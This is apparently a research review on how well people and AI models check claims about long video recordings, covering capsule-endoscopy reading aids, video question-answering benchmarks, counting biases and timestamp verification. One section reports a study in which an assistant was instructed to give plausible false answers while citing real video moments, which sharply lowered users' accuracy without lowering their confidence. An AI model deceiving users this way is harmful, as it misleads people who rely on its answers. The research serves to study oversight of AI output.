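The low-prevalence effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets among the ordinary still displays and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer real targets, but the improvement was mostly limited to the kind of target that had been planted. By analogy, inserting test clips of people in the cage might help a viewer notice real visitors without helping them notice forklifts hitting racks.

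Some misses probably come from lapses in attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Caution alone does not easily explain this finding. Cautious viewers can be asked to report doubtful cases, but they have none to report when their attention has drifted.

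Still images and video also differ in how long the evidence stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance tasks, in which signals come and go, with medical screening, in which an image stays on view until the examiner moves on. A recording shares features of both, because an event passes in seconds but the viewer can stop and go back. People only go back if something has caught their attention, so rewinding helps them check doubtful sightings but not find events they never noticed.

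The participants in these experiments knew what to look for. A viewer who checks only the claim about the cage has the same advantage, but one who checks the claims about the cage, the dock, the door and the racks in a single pass has to keep several targets in mind for ten hours.

### Capsule endoscopy and playback speed

Doctors who read capsule endoscopies look for events in long recordings as part of their job. The patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which films the gut as it passes through. A typical recording lasts about eight hours and contains around 50,000 images, which the doctor checks for bleeding, ulcers, tumours and other lesions in the small bowel. A report that the bowel looks normal is an absence claim about all the images, and a lesion may appear in only a few of them.

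Readers of capsule endoscopy videos often disagree about what they see. *Inter/Intra-Observer Agreement in Video-Capsule Endoscopy* combined 579 measurements of agreement from 60 studies. It rated agreement as good or perfect in only 23 per cent of comparisons between different readers, and in only 36 per cent of comparisons between two readings by the same person. Readers also miss more when they are tired. *New Generation Express View* cites a study in which experienced readers detected 20 per cent fewer lesions after their first recording.

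Readers can save time by playing the images faster. According to *Training in Capsule Endoscopy*, reading software can show between five and forty images per second. At ten per second, 50,000 images take 83 minutes, and at forty they take 21. At the faster speed, a lesion visible in a single image stays on the screen for a fortieth of a second instead of a tenth. *New Generation Express View* reports that readers often raise the speed and that this makes them miss an unacceptable number of lesions. The speed recommended in Europe for the small bowel is ten images per second.

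Speeding up surveillance footage would save a similar share of the time. At four times normal speed, the loading bay recording takes two and a half hours and a four-second visit to the cage lasts one second. The vigilance research suggests that detection would decline more steeply, because signals are shorter and events come faster, but that the shorter watch would leave less time for it to decline. Which effect is larger probably depends on the event and would need testing. A lorry that unloads for half an hour would still be on the screen for seven and a half minutes, and few people would miss it.

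### Reading capsule videos with AI

Several trials have compared standard reading with reading assisted by software that detects lesions. Both are checked against other people's judgements, because there is no independent record of what was in the bowel. Each pair of figures in the table gives standard reading first.

| Trial | Patients | Mean reading time | Main result | Who established the truth |
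|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spada and colleagues | 133 | 33.7 and 3.8 minutes | potential bleeding source found in 62.4% and 73.7% of patients | a board of five experts |
| Miyazono and colleagues | 249 | 17.9 and 13.7 minutes | 86.4% and 98.8% of lesions found | agreement between the two readers, with a third to settle differences |
| *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* | 242 | 38.1 and 18.3 minutes | sensitivity 96.5% and 95.3%, specificity 85.3% and 96.5% | two experts |

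Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the reader reports, and specificity is the share of cases without a finding that the reader calls clear.

*AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest time saving. At 14 European centres, an experienced reader first read each recording in the standard way, with access to the patient's history. A reader at another centre, who didn't know the first result, then saw only the images the software had selected, at two to five per second. Of 133 patients, the assisted readers found potential bleeding sources in 98 and the standard readers in 82. The assisted readers reported a potential source in at least 16 of the 51 patients in whom the standard readers had found nothing relevant. If those findings were real, almost a third of the negative results from complete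 readings by experts were wrong. Some of the lesions were only moderately likely to bleed, and the manufacturer supplied the system.

The assisted reader in this trial could not see the images that the software left out. A normal result means that the reader saw no lesion in the selected images and that the software selected at least one image of every lesion, but the reader can check only the first part. The board's review offers some protection in the trial, but a hospital that adopted the method to save time would not normally have a board.

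In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) tested software that draws boxes around possible lesions without hiding any images. Two experienced doctors each read about half of the 249 recordings in the ordinary way and the other half with the boxes. Ordinary reading missed 211 of 1,550 lesions (13.6 per cent), and assisted reading missed 18 (1.2 per cent). The boxes saved only about four minutes per recording. The software was set to flag anything remotely suspicious, and it drew an average of 1,470 boxes per recording, 63 per cent of which did not contain a confirmed lesion. The doctors rejected almost all of these false alarms. They could also look outside the boxes, but every lesion they recorded had a box around it.

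The per-patient figures measure absence claims directly. Fifty-seven patients had an angioectasia, a small cluster of widened blood vessels that can bleed. Readers using the ordinary method found none in 20 of them. They reported no angioectasia in 212 patients and were wrong about those 20, roughly one in eleven. Some of these errors may have been disagreements about what to call a red patch, since the readers had to distinguish an angioectasia from simple redness.

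Readers seem to have been most likely to miss every lesion in patients who had few. Ordinary reading missed 10.5 per cent of individual erosions, which are areas of damage to the bowel lining, but missed every erosion in 23 of the 98 patients who had any. Patients had more than eight erosions on average, so this would be very rare if each erosion had the same independent chance of being overlooked. A reader needs to find only one erosion to conclude correctly that a patient has any, so overlooking one changes that conclusion only if the reader finds no others.

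Miyazono and colleagues counted a lesion as real if both readers recorded it, or if only one did and the third doctor confirmed it, so the total leaves out lesions that both readers missed. Ordinary reading found about 86 per cent of the lesions that assisted reading found, and another 18 that assisted reading missed. If those 18 were also 86 per cent of the lesions that assisted reading missed, both readers missed roughly three more. The real number is probably higher, because both readers are likely to miss a faint lesion.

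In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a trial at two British centres, sensitivity was about the same with and without the software, but reading time fell by half and false findings became less common. In the pooled studies reported in *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, by contrast, sensitivity rose from 86.0 to 92.4 per cent and specificity fell from 99.8 to 53.7 per cent. Such differences may depend as much on how the software presents its suggestions, and how readily doctors reject them, as on how well it recognises lesions. The shorter reading times are the more consistent result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a systematic review, reports that it remains uncertain whether patients end up healthier.

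### Answers from an assistant

Unlike software that marks possible lesions, which gives the reader something to inspect, a chat assistant answers in words that the viewer can accept without opening the video. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what people do in that situation. They recruited participants online in the United States and Britain. The 917 who completed the study and passed an attention check each answered nine questions, for a total of 8,253 tasks.

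The study had three rounds, on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each round, participants had three videos and up to 15 minutes to answer three questions. Half the videos lasted about a minute or less, and the others between one and five minutes. Møller and colleagues randomly assigned participants to short or long videos and to one of three conditions. A control group had only the videos. A second group also had an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. The third group had the same assistant, but the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the last round. Participants could use the videos and the assistant as much or as little as they liked, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

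Three AI models judged the written answers against a reference, and the majority decided. Their verdicts agreed closely with human judges' verdicts on a sample of 603. Møller and colleagues counted a participant as having watched the relevant segment if the viewing record covered more than half of it.

With the helpful assistant, accuracy depended much less on whether participants had watched the relevant segment. In the control group, participants who had not watched it were less accurate by 30 percentage points on short videos and 37 points on long ones. With the helpful assistant, these gaps were 5 and 8 points. Participants who did watch the segment of a long video were also more accurate with the assistant, at 93.3 per cent against 86.2 per cent.

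Among participants who had not watched the segment, accuracy with the deceiving assistant fell to around 20 per cent, about 30 points below that of control participants who hadn't watched it either. The assistant's wrong answers therefore left people worse off than if they had relied on partial viewing, prior knowledge and guesswork. Accuracy fell much less among participants who had watched the segment, by 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions. It was slightly lower among people who hadn't watched the segment, but having an assistant, truthful or deceiving, made little difference.

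Participants chose whether to watch, so the difference between watchers and non-watchers partly reflects differences between the people themselves. Careful participants may have been more likely both to watch and to notice a suspicious answer. Comparing whole conditions avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned an assistant. Among watchers and non-watchers combined, roughly 40 to 45 per cent of answers about long videos were right with the deceiving assistant, compared with about 75 per cent in the control group.

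Participants relied on the assistant more as the study went on. In the group whose assistant stayed helpful, people answered 37 per cent of questions about long videos from the assistant alone in the first round and 59 per cent in the third. With the deceptive assistant in the third round, the share was 51 per cent. Some participants asked the assistant and then watched the segment, as someone checking its answer would. They did this for 14 per cent of questions about long videos when the assistant was deceptive and 10 per cent when it was helpful. For short videos, the shares were 16 and 8 per cent. A minority evidently became suspicious. For long videos, participants with the deceptive assistant still finished 24 per cent faster than the control group.

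Checking would have taken little time, because the videos were all under five minutes long and the assistant had instructions to refer to real moments in them even when it gave false facts about them. But the participants had been asked to answer questions, not to check the assistant, and they had already had two rounds to learn that it was usually right. A rater whose job is to find errors may be more careful. In a related experiment where people were asked to check answers about text documents, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that they caught fewer wrong answers when an AI explained the answer than when they saw relevant passages from the source.

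The 54 questions asked for facts that a viewer could find at one point in one video, such as the gallery that the thieves entered or the material of the submersible's hull. Several answers were numbers, but mostly ones a narrator would state, such as how many suspects faced charges. One question asked what the submersible's operator did after safety problems in 2022, and the answer was "nothing", but the video covered that point. No question required a participant to establish that something never happened in the footage or to count events scattered through it. To check claims of those kinds, a participant who distrusted the assistant would have had to watch the whole video, and the experiment did not measure how many would do so.

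### What missed events do to each kind of claim

A viewer who misses some events has weaker evidence for an absence claim, even after watching the entire recording. Suppose the viewer has an 86.4 per cent chance of noticing a single visit to the cage, the share of lesions that Miyazono and colleagues found in ordinary reading. If the cage stays empty in 80 per cent of such recordings, seeing nobody in all ten hours raises the probability of absence to about 97 per cent. If the chance of noticing a visit is instead 65 per cent, the rate at which ordinary reading identified patients with angioectasias, the probability of absence rises to 92 per cent. These rates come from a different task and only illustrate the size of the effect.

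Counts tend to be too low. A viewer with the same 0.864 chance of noticing each lorry will count about twelve of fourteen unloadings on average, and will count all fourteen only 13 per cent of the time. A single viewing will therefore usually fail to confirm the claim "exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded", even when it is true.

| Lorries actually unloaded | Chance that the viewer counts fourteen |
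|---|---|
| 14 | 13% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 16 | 29% |
| 17 | 22% |

A viewer is more than twice as likely to count fourteen lorries when sixteen were unloaded as when fourteen were. This assumes that the viewer misses lorries independently and never counts one twice. Real viewers would probably miss fewer lorries than lesions, since a lorry is large and stays for a while. If they missed fewer than about one lorry in fifteen, a count of fourteen would be most likely when exactly fourteen were unloaded, although counts would still tend to be too low. The claim "at least fourteen" avoids this problem, because finding fourteen different unloadings confirms it even if the viewer missed others.

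Missed events weaken an order claim only if it depends on absence. Two clips can still confirm that one locking came before one setting, but a viewer checking whether the first locking came before the first setting may have missed an earlier setting. For duration claims, overlooking a period when the door was open makes the total too short, and overlooking a brief closure during a long opening makes it too long.

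A confirmed sighting is good evidence even if the viewer missed many other events. People sometimes report things that didn't happen, but a reported sighting comes with a time, so someone else can replay the clip and check whether, for example, a forklift hit a rack. When a viewer misses an event, no time is recorded for it, so a second person has to search the footage again to find it.

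## How often models are right about each kind of claim

Checking finds more errors when the answers are more likely to be wrong, so a rater with limited time needs to know how often models get each kind of claim wrong, as well as how long each kind takes to check. Models may often be wrong about claims that a person can check in a minute, and often right about claims that take hours to check.

### How NexSight accepts a question

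An error rate means little if the reference answers are wrong, and reference counts are especially hard to trust. Xie and colleagues designed NexSight to address this problem. It has 310 questions about 108 videos, which total 74 hours and average about 41 minutes each.

The pipeline divides a video into 72 equal parts, takes one frame at random from each and has a model describe them. The model uses the resulting timeline to propose a question, a draft answer and a plan, which lists the stretches of video to examine and the counterexamples to look for. The pipeline then takes closely spaced frames from those stretches of the original video. To establish when a change happened, the frames have to show the scene before and after it.

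Next, a verifier answers the question from these frames without seeing the draft answer or the reasoning behind it. Xie and colleagues hide the draft because a verifier that sees it tends to confirm it instead of working out the answer. A second reviewer, a person or a separate AI system, also answers without seeing the draft. The pipeline also checks neighbouring stretches for counterexamples, such as an event it missed or counted twice. For counts and first or last occurrences, it searches a wider range and records how far it searched. If the evidence does not settle a question, the pipeline collects more evidence, revises the question or rejects it.

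These checks make a wrong reference answer less likely, but they may also remove some of the hardest questions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and acted as the verifier, and Xie and colleagues then tested the same model. If the model could not work out a count even from closely spaced frames, that count would probably not have become a question.

### Order and counts

In the main test, a model starts with a sparse overview of the video and then requests stretches to examine more closely. GPT-5.6 Sol received an average of about 200 frames per question. It answered 54.52 per cent of the questions correctly in its better run and 53.23 per cent in a run where it also kept notes. When Xie and colleagues gave it the annotated evidence directly, it answered 79.35 per cent correctly. The search results in the table come from the runs with notes.

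| What the question asks for | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the evidence | DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fact, with no hint of when it appears | 69 | 65.22% | 89.9% | 50.72% |
| the order of separate events | 60 | 30.00% | 71.7% | 43.33% |
| a count across several stretches | 32 | 71.88% | 87.5% | 65.62% |
| who is who after a cut or an obstruction | 45 | 53.33% | 73.3% | 53.33% |
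| how something changed | 54 | 55.56% | 72.2% | 44.44% |
| when something starts or ends | 50 | 50.00% | 82.0% | 48.00% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on order, although a person can check an order claim with two clips if each event happens only once. It did best on counts, which a person can confirm only by watching the whole video. Suppose a rater checks 100 answers of each kind, with the error rates in the table. If the model gives correct timestamps and an order claim takes a minute to check, the rater finds 70 order errors in an hour and forty minutes, or about 42 an hour. Checking the 100 counts at normal speed takes about 69 hours, and the rater finds 28 errors, or about one every two and a half hours.

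The results don't show that counts are generally easier for models than order. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way for counts, which had only 32 questions, and about 12 for order. The gap between the two scores is too large to be explained by chance, but it may reflect how Xie and colleagues selected the questions. On VES-Bench, models did far better on order than on counts, and on EC-Bench the best model gave the exact number for less than a quarter of the counting questions. VES-Bench questions have four answer options, while on NexSight models write their own answers. The pattern also differs between models on the same questions. DeepSeek's model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on order and slightly worse on counts, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, did poorly on both, at 18 and 22 per cent.

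Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors seem to come from failing to find the right footage. Of the 145 questions it got wrong while searching and keeping notes, it answered 101 correctly when given the annotated evidence. On order questions, its correct answers rose from 18 to 43 out of 60. Part of the improvement may come from the higher reasoning setting that Xie and colleagues used in the test with evidence. Even with the relevant frames, the model got 17 of the 60 order questions wrong, so a rater cannot assume that an answer is right because the model found the right moments.

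Finding more of the evidence also helped with some kinds of question but not others. In the test described earlier, which was limited to 128 frames per question, GPT-5.6 Sol found about twice as much of the evidence when it chose which stretches of video to view. Its overall accuracy rose only from 36.13 to 40.97 per cent, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 6 to 36 per cent on start and end times and from 35 to 45 per cent on facts, but stayed about the same or fell on counts, order and identity. Questions about order or count usually depend on several stretches of video, while one is often enough to settle a fact or a time.

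Training can change these error rates quickly. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 5,900 examples from other videos, including records of another model searching for answers. Its accuracy on counts rose from 16 to 53 per cent, and on order from 8 to 28 per cent. Raters who use one model's weaknesses to decide what to check would therefore need new figures for its successor.

### When the right option is missing

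NexSight has no questions about whether something never happened. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested something related by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions. They used EgoSchema's three-minute clips and Video-MME, a general test whose longest videos also supplied the footage for NexSight. Most models received 64 frames per video. In one version, "none of the above" replaced the correct option. In another, the models had to choose from the remaining options with no hint that all of them might be wrong.

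| Model | Dataset | Correct on the original question | Chose "none of the above" | Rejected all options without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | EgoSchema | 72.0% | 60.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | EgoSchema | 65.6% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | EgoSchema | 79.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Video-MME | 68.9% | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video-MME | 67.0% | 17.4% | 0.7% |

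InternVL3-8B had the highest score on the original EgoSchema questions but rarely detected when the right answer was missing. High accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will reject a false suggestion. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

More frames made the models better at the original questions but worse at noticing the missing answer. Gemma3-12B chose "none of the above" 30.9 per cent of the time with 8 frames, 29.2 per cent with 16 and 25.4 per cent with 32. When the model could reject all the options in its own words, the decline was steeper, from 24.5 to 18.4 and then 11.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues also padded the 8 frames with copies of the last one, which made almost no difference. The decline therefore seems to come from the content of the extra frames, not the longer input. The model may find something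 in those frames that fits one of the wrong options.

Rejecting a list of options is different from claiming that an event never happens. Suppose the question is what a driver carries into the storage cage, and the options are a ladder, a crate and a broom. A viewer who sees the driver carry in a parcel can reject all three after a few seconds of footage. A viewer needs all ten hours to claim that nobody enters the cage. More frames leave smaller gaps in which a visitor could go unseen, so they should make an absence claim easier to support. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore don't show that models get worse at confirming absence when given more frames, but they do show that models often accept a wrong suggestion. That could matter if the manager asks who entered the cage when nobody did.

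Asking the models to compare each option with the video before answering helped considerably. It raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none of the above" from 17.4 to 48.2 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the original questions from 67.0 to 63.9 per cent and lengthened its answers from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

### Searching for a moment that isn't there

A search for an event that never happens is closer to an absence claim. In moment retrieval, a system is given a description, such as "a corner kick", and returns the start and end times of the matching part of a video. Most datasets for this task assume that every description has exactly one match. *Retrieving Any Relevant Moments* (Ding, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of about 22,000 descriptions of events in football matches, of which 51 per cent match nothing in the clip and 18 per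 cent match several moments. The clips last 150 seconds, and the systems receive one frame per second. The unmatched descriptions are realistic because they describe events from other parts of a match. For example, a description may mention a missed shot by France when the clip contains a shot by France but not a missed one.

Systems designed to find one matching moment per description almost always returned one, even when the video contained no match. Ding and colleagues added a component that estimates whether any match exists. They measured the chance that each system scores a description with a match higher than one without, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The best system with the new component reached 79 per cent. General-purpose models without special training did much worse, with Qwen3-VL-32B at 58 per cent and its 4-billion-parameter version slightly below 50.

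The reported F1 score for rejection also makes the new component look more effective than it is. The score combines the share of unmatched descriptions that a system rejects with the share of its rejections that are right. The original systems scored between 0 and 7 out of 100, and those with the new component scored 62 to 64. However, a system that rejected every description would score about 68 if the test set has the same share of unmatched descriptions as the whole dataset.

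When Ding and colleagues shortened the search descriptions to about three keywords, one system's ability to separate the two cases fell from 74 per cent to 55 per cent. A manager who types "person storage cage" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who writes a full sentence.

The loading bay recording is as long as 240 of these clips. If a system wrongly reported a visit in 1 per cent of empty clips, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one visit in about 91 per cent of empty ten-hour recordings. A rater could dismiss each false alarm with a short look. Raising the system's threshold for reporting a visit would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more real visits.

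Finding one occurrence was also much easier for these systems than finding all of them. When a description had several matches, the best system found only 19 per cent of those after the first, even with five attempts. This figure averages results over several standards, some of them strict, for how closely the times had to agree. Such a system could support an existence claim with a good clip and still give a count that is far too low.

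### Answers about things the video does not show

Models often answer even when the footage doesn't contain the answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,721 questions about clips of 3 to 60 seconds. Nothing in the clip helps to answer 631 of them, because what they ask about is out of frame, too blurred to read, or happens before or after the clip. When asked for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra answered that the video didn't contain enough information for 48 per cent of these questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 39 per cent. None of the eight open models did so for more than 27 per cent. On questions that the clip does answer, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right about 97 per cent of the time.

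The instructions made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that they could answer, guess or decline, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 78 per cent of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 86 per cent. Gemini also declined about a third of the questions where the clip had enough clues for a sensible guess. A rater who gets a confident answer about the cage should therefore check whether the model was told it could decline.

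### Events that last less than a second

Half of the videos in *Moment-Video* last about eight seconds or less, and the median event in an annotated sample lasted 0.54 seconds. Reviewers examined the frames that five models received for 300 questions. At one frame per second, they could clearly see 42 to 44 per cent of the events needed to answer the questions. At eight frames per second, with the total number of frames capped for most models, they could clearly see 90 to 97 per cent.

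The table compares questions about whether a brief event occurred, or what changed at that moment, with questions about how many times something happened. The human figures come from a sample of 200 questions of all types.

| Viewer and input | Occurrence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| People, full video | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro, maker's default settings | 50.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 frame per second | 32.6% | 19.7% |
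| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 frames per second | 42.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16 frames per second | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 1 frame per second | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 16 frames per second | 24.4% | 18.0% |

People did about equally well on occurrence and count questions, while Seed-2.0-Pro, the best model overall, did much worse on counts. Its lead depends partly on how it received the video. With at most 64 frames taken at one per second, its overall accuracy fell from 39.6 to 24.0 per cent, below that of two smaller models from the same family. The occurrence questions include some about events that did not happen, but these have no separate score, so we can learn little from the table about absence claims.

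Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with five frames per second but not with more, and Qwen3.5-27B improved only slightly on occurrence and not at all on counts. Reviewers judged that eight frames per second gave four open models enough visual evidence for at least 278 of the 300 questions, yet the models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly. People who judged the same brief events from the full video did much better, so most of the questions were answerable.

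Accuracy on counts also depends on the order of the frames, but accuracy on occurrence does not. When the researchers shuffled the frames, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counts fell from 21 to 11 per cent, while its accuracy on occurrence stayed at about 29 per cent. Gemma-4-31B showed the same pattern. One frame can be enough to show that an event occurred, but without the order a model can hardly determine whether two frames show the same event or separate ones.

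Seed-2.0-Pro was right more than 41 per cent of the time on videos under 20 seconds, but on only one of the 21 videos longer than three minutes. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few long videos, and they may also differ in content. Lower accuracy on longer videos is still a concern for a ten-hour recording, in which a visit to the cage could last only a second or two.

### Numbers that models prefer

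Some wrong counts occur because models tend to give certain numbers. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,600 computer-generated clips, each five seconds long and showing between 5 and 50 cubes or spheres. The objects don't move, but the camera turns, so some of them may leave the picture and come back. Models received ten frames per clip. The test used exactly 100 clips for each of 26 numbers, whereas the median count in the nine existing datasets that Chapus and colleagues surveyed was five or lower, so a model can score well on those datasets without being able to count much higher.

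The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number for 27.6 per cent of the clips. On a subset of 104 clips, people who saw the same ten frames were right 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent for the best models.

LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, came second at 26.8 per cent, but mostly because the numbers it gave most often were sometimes right. Five numbers made up about 80 per cent of its answers. The last column of the table is calculated from figures reported by Chapus and colleagues.

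| Answer | Times the model gave it | Times it was right | Share of these answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 716 | 95 | 13% |
| 30 | 628 | 43 | 7% |
| 50 | 373 | 94 | 25% |
| 12 | 224 | 87 | 39% |
| 10 | 124 | 49 | 40% |

The model was right for 95 per cent of clips with 20 objects, but only 13 per cent of its "20" answers were right, because it gave the same answer for many other numbers. It never answered "40", so it got all 100 clips with 40 objects wrong. A rater deciding whether to check an answer sees only that answer, so the second percentage is the one that matters. It depends on how common each true number is, and small numbers are usually much more common than large ones in real recordings.

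The habit was weaker but still visible in the two commercial models. GPT-5.4 answered "39" far more often than any neighbouring number, and "30" less often than the numbers around it. Its accuracy fell from 95 per cent with 5 objects to 7 per cent with 20. Only 25.7 per cent of its answers were exact, but 70.5 per cent were within 10 per cent of the truth. Such a model could support a claim that about twenty lorries came, but not that exactly twenty did.

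Counting stationary objects in a five-second clip is very different from counting events spread over hours, so these percentages don't show how often a model would count lorries correctly. They also can't be compared with NexSight's 71.88 per cent, because the models there could search the video and the questions had passed a check by one of the models. It isn't known whether models also prefer certain numbers when they count events, but a developer could test this by comparing a model's answers with the true counts across many recordings.

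### Total duration

None of these tests reports a score for how long a state lasts in total. The closest are NexSight's questions about when something starts or ends, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered half of them correctly. To work out how long the loading-bay door stood open, a model would need six times, the start and end of each of the three intervals. If it had a 50% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all six right in one case out of 64.

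That calculation is too pessimistic for the total, because an error of ten seconds at each boundary would change a two-hour total by at most a minute, while a missed opening could change it by half an hour or more. The error rate for total duration may therefore depend more on whether the model finds every interval, as it must for a count, than on how precisely it times each one.

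## Procedures that make claims cheaper to check

A rater can check an answer faster if the system that produced it also supplies something to check, such as the times of the relevant clips or a label for every part of the recording. Other models can also do some of the checking. These procedures work best for claims that a short clip can settle. For absence claims, exact counts and total durations, they break the claim into many small ones or search for a counterexample. The rater then has to trust labels or a search that may have missed something.

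### Cited timestamps with automatic checking

A model can give a precise time for an event that never happened. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system that checks each cited time before the user sees the answer. The system takes one frame every five seconds, and a small vision model describes each frame. A language model then receives the five descriptions that best match the question and drafts an answer as separate claims, each with a timestamp.

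To verify a claim, the system extracts the frame at the cited time from the video file. The vision model describes this frame without seeing the claim. A third model, trained for natural language inference, then decides whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the description doesn't support the claim, the system tries the frames five seconds later and earlier. It marks the claim as grounded once a description supports it, and otherwise as unverified. The user also sees the frame used for the verdict. On a laptop, the check takes about 0.6 seconds per claim.

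Kumar tested this design and two simpler ones on 40 claims from 12 questions about a ten-minute animated film. In the simplest, the vision model received the frame and the claim together and checked whether the image supported the claim. It accepted all 40, including one about a blue car, although the film has no car. In the next, the vision model described the frame without access to the claim, and a general language model compared that description with the claim. With strict instructions, the language model rejected all 40 claims, one of them because it mentioned a squirrel and the description mentioned a "squirrel character". With softer instructions, it accepted all 40.

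The version with the inference model gave more useful results.

| Type of question | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about something in the film | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| with a false premise | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| about the beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The three supported claims in the middle row were true but evasive. For example, the film has no human character, but a question about who that character was got the answer that "the character" was peeking out from behind a rock. The system therefore caught all 11 invented claims, but a system that misses almost a quarter of such claims in the long run could still catch all 11 in a sample this small. Kumar also reports the overall share of claims flagged as 68 per cent in one table and 30 per cent in another. The breakdown by question adds up to 30 per cent.

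The same vision model describes the video for both the draft and the check. If it mistakes a forklift stopping short of a rack for a collision, it may repeat the mistake, in which case the system will mark the claim as grounded. The check also ignores whether the frame comes from the right part of the video. Questions about the beginning of the film could retrieve frames from anywhere, and the verifier approved most of the resulting claims because they were true of the frames they cited. It could likewise approve a clip of someone locking the door without establishing that this was the first time the door was locked.

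The system can't confirm absence. It gave seven of the 11 invented claims the verdict "neither", because a description of a frame without a car rarely mentions that there is no car. True claims of absence have the same problem. The description of a frame from the loading bay might mention shelves and boxes but not that the storage cage is empty, so the system would mark "nobody enters the storage cage" as unverified whether or not it was true. Even if the description did mention an empty cage, it would support the claim for only one moment of the ten hours.

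For answers that need several clips, *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) describes a check in which an independent model sees only the cited clips, slightly extended, and must reach the same answer. For a duration, the model describes each clip with its time and then adds up the intervals, and the total must fall within a tolerance set in advance. This check can expose a missing clip in an order claim or a total that doesn't follow from the cited clips, but not an event that the answer left out of a count. For example, if fifteen lorries were unloaded and the answer cites fourteen, the second model will also count fourteen.

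An answer can still be correct when its citations fail a check. *EG-VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions that require both an answer and its evidence, found a large gap between how often models answered correctly and how often their evidence was faithful, even among strong commercial models.

Some systems use the result of a check to change the answer. *Think, Then Verify* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement about what the video must show, and chooses one clue that would distinguish the options. A verifier finds the stretch of video most likely to contain the clue and examines up to five frames at a time. If it can't confirm the clue, the system writes new hypotheses and a new clue. This suits questions with one correct option among several, and the system answered 81.0 per cent correctly on a subset of EgoSchema. But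 because a failed search only leads to another guess, repeated failures are never combined as evidence that the event didn't happen.

### Labels for every segment

A model can also label the whole recording before anyone asks a question. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for police body-worn cameras, developed with the police department in Rochester, New York. The system divides each recording into 30-second windows and passes one frame per second, with the sound, to a single model. The model writes a description and a transcript, counts the people in view, scores how unusual the window is and assigns one of three labels, from "Boring" to "Must absolutely watch".

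A complete timeline splits "nobody enters the storage cage" into many small claims. With one-minute segments, the loading bay recording has 600 labels such as "cage empty, 04:10 to 04:11", and a rater can check any of them in a minute. If the model wrongly labelled a single visit as "empty", a rater who checks 60 random labels has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the same as a rater who watches 60 random minutes without labels. The labels help only because the model has already searched every minute, so the rater needs to know how often the model misses a visit.

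Random checks are a slow way to measure how often a model misses rare events. Suppose one ten-hour recording in five contains a single one-minute visit to a cage. Only one minute in 3,000 then shows somebody in the cage, so a model that labelled every minute "empty" would be right 99.97 per cent of the time. Raters would have to watch about 3,000 hours of random footage to find 60 visits. Staff could instead stage 60 visits in test recordings. If the model labels all of them correctly, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such visits below about 5 per cent. That limit may not hold for real intruders, who may be harder to see than staff in staged visits.

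Keita and colleagues tested OmniEye's labels on 500 random windows. Two trained annotators judged whether each window was worth reviewing, without seeing the system's output.

| OmniEye's label | Windows | Worth reviewing, annotator A | Worth reviewing, annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boring | 332 | 44% | 8% |
| Could be interesting | 153 | 76% | 16% |
| Must absolutely watch | 15 | 100% | 60% |

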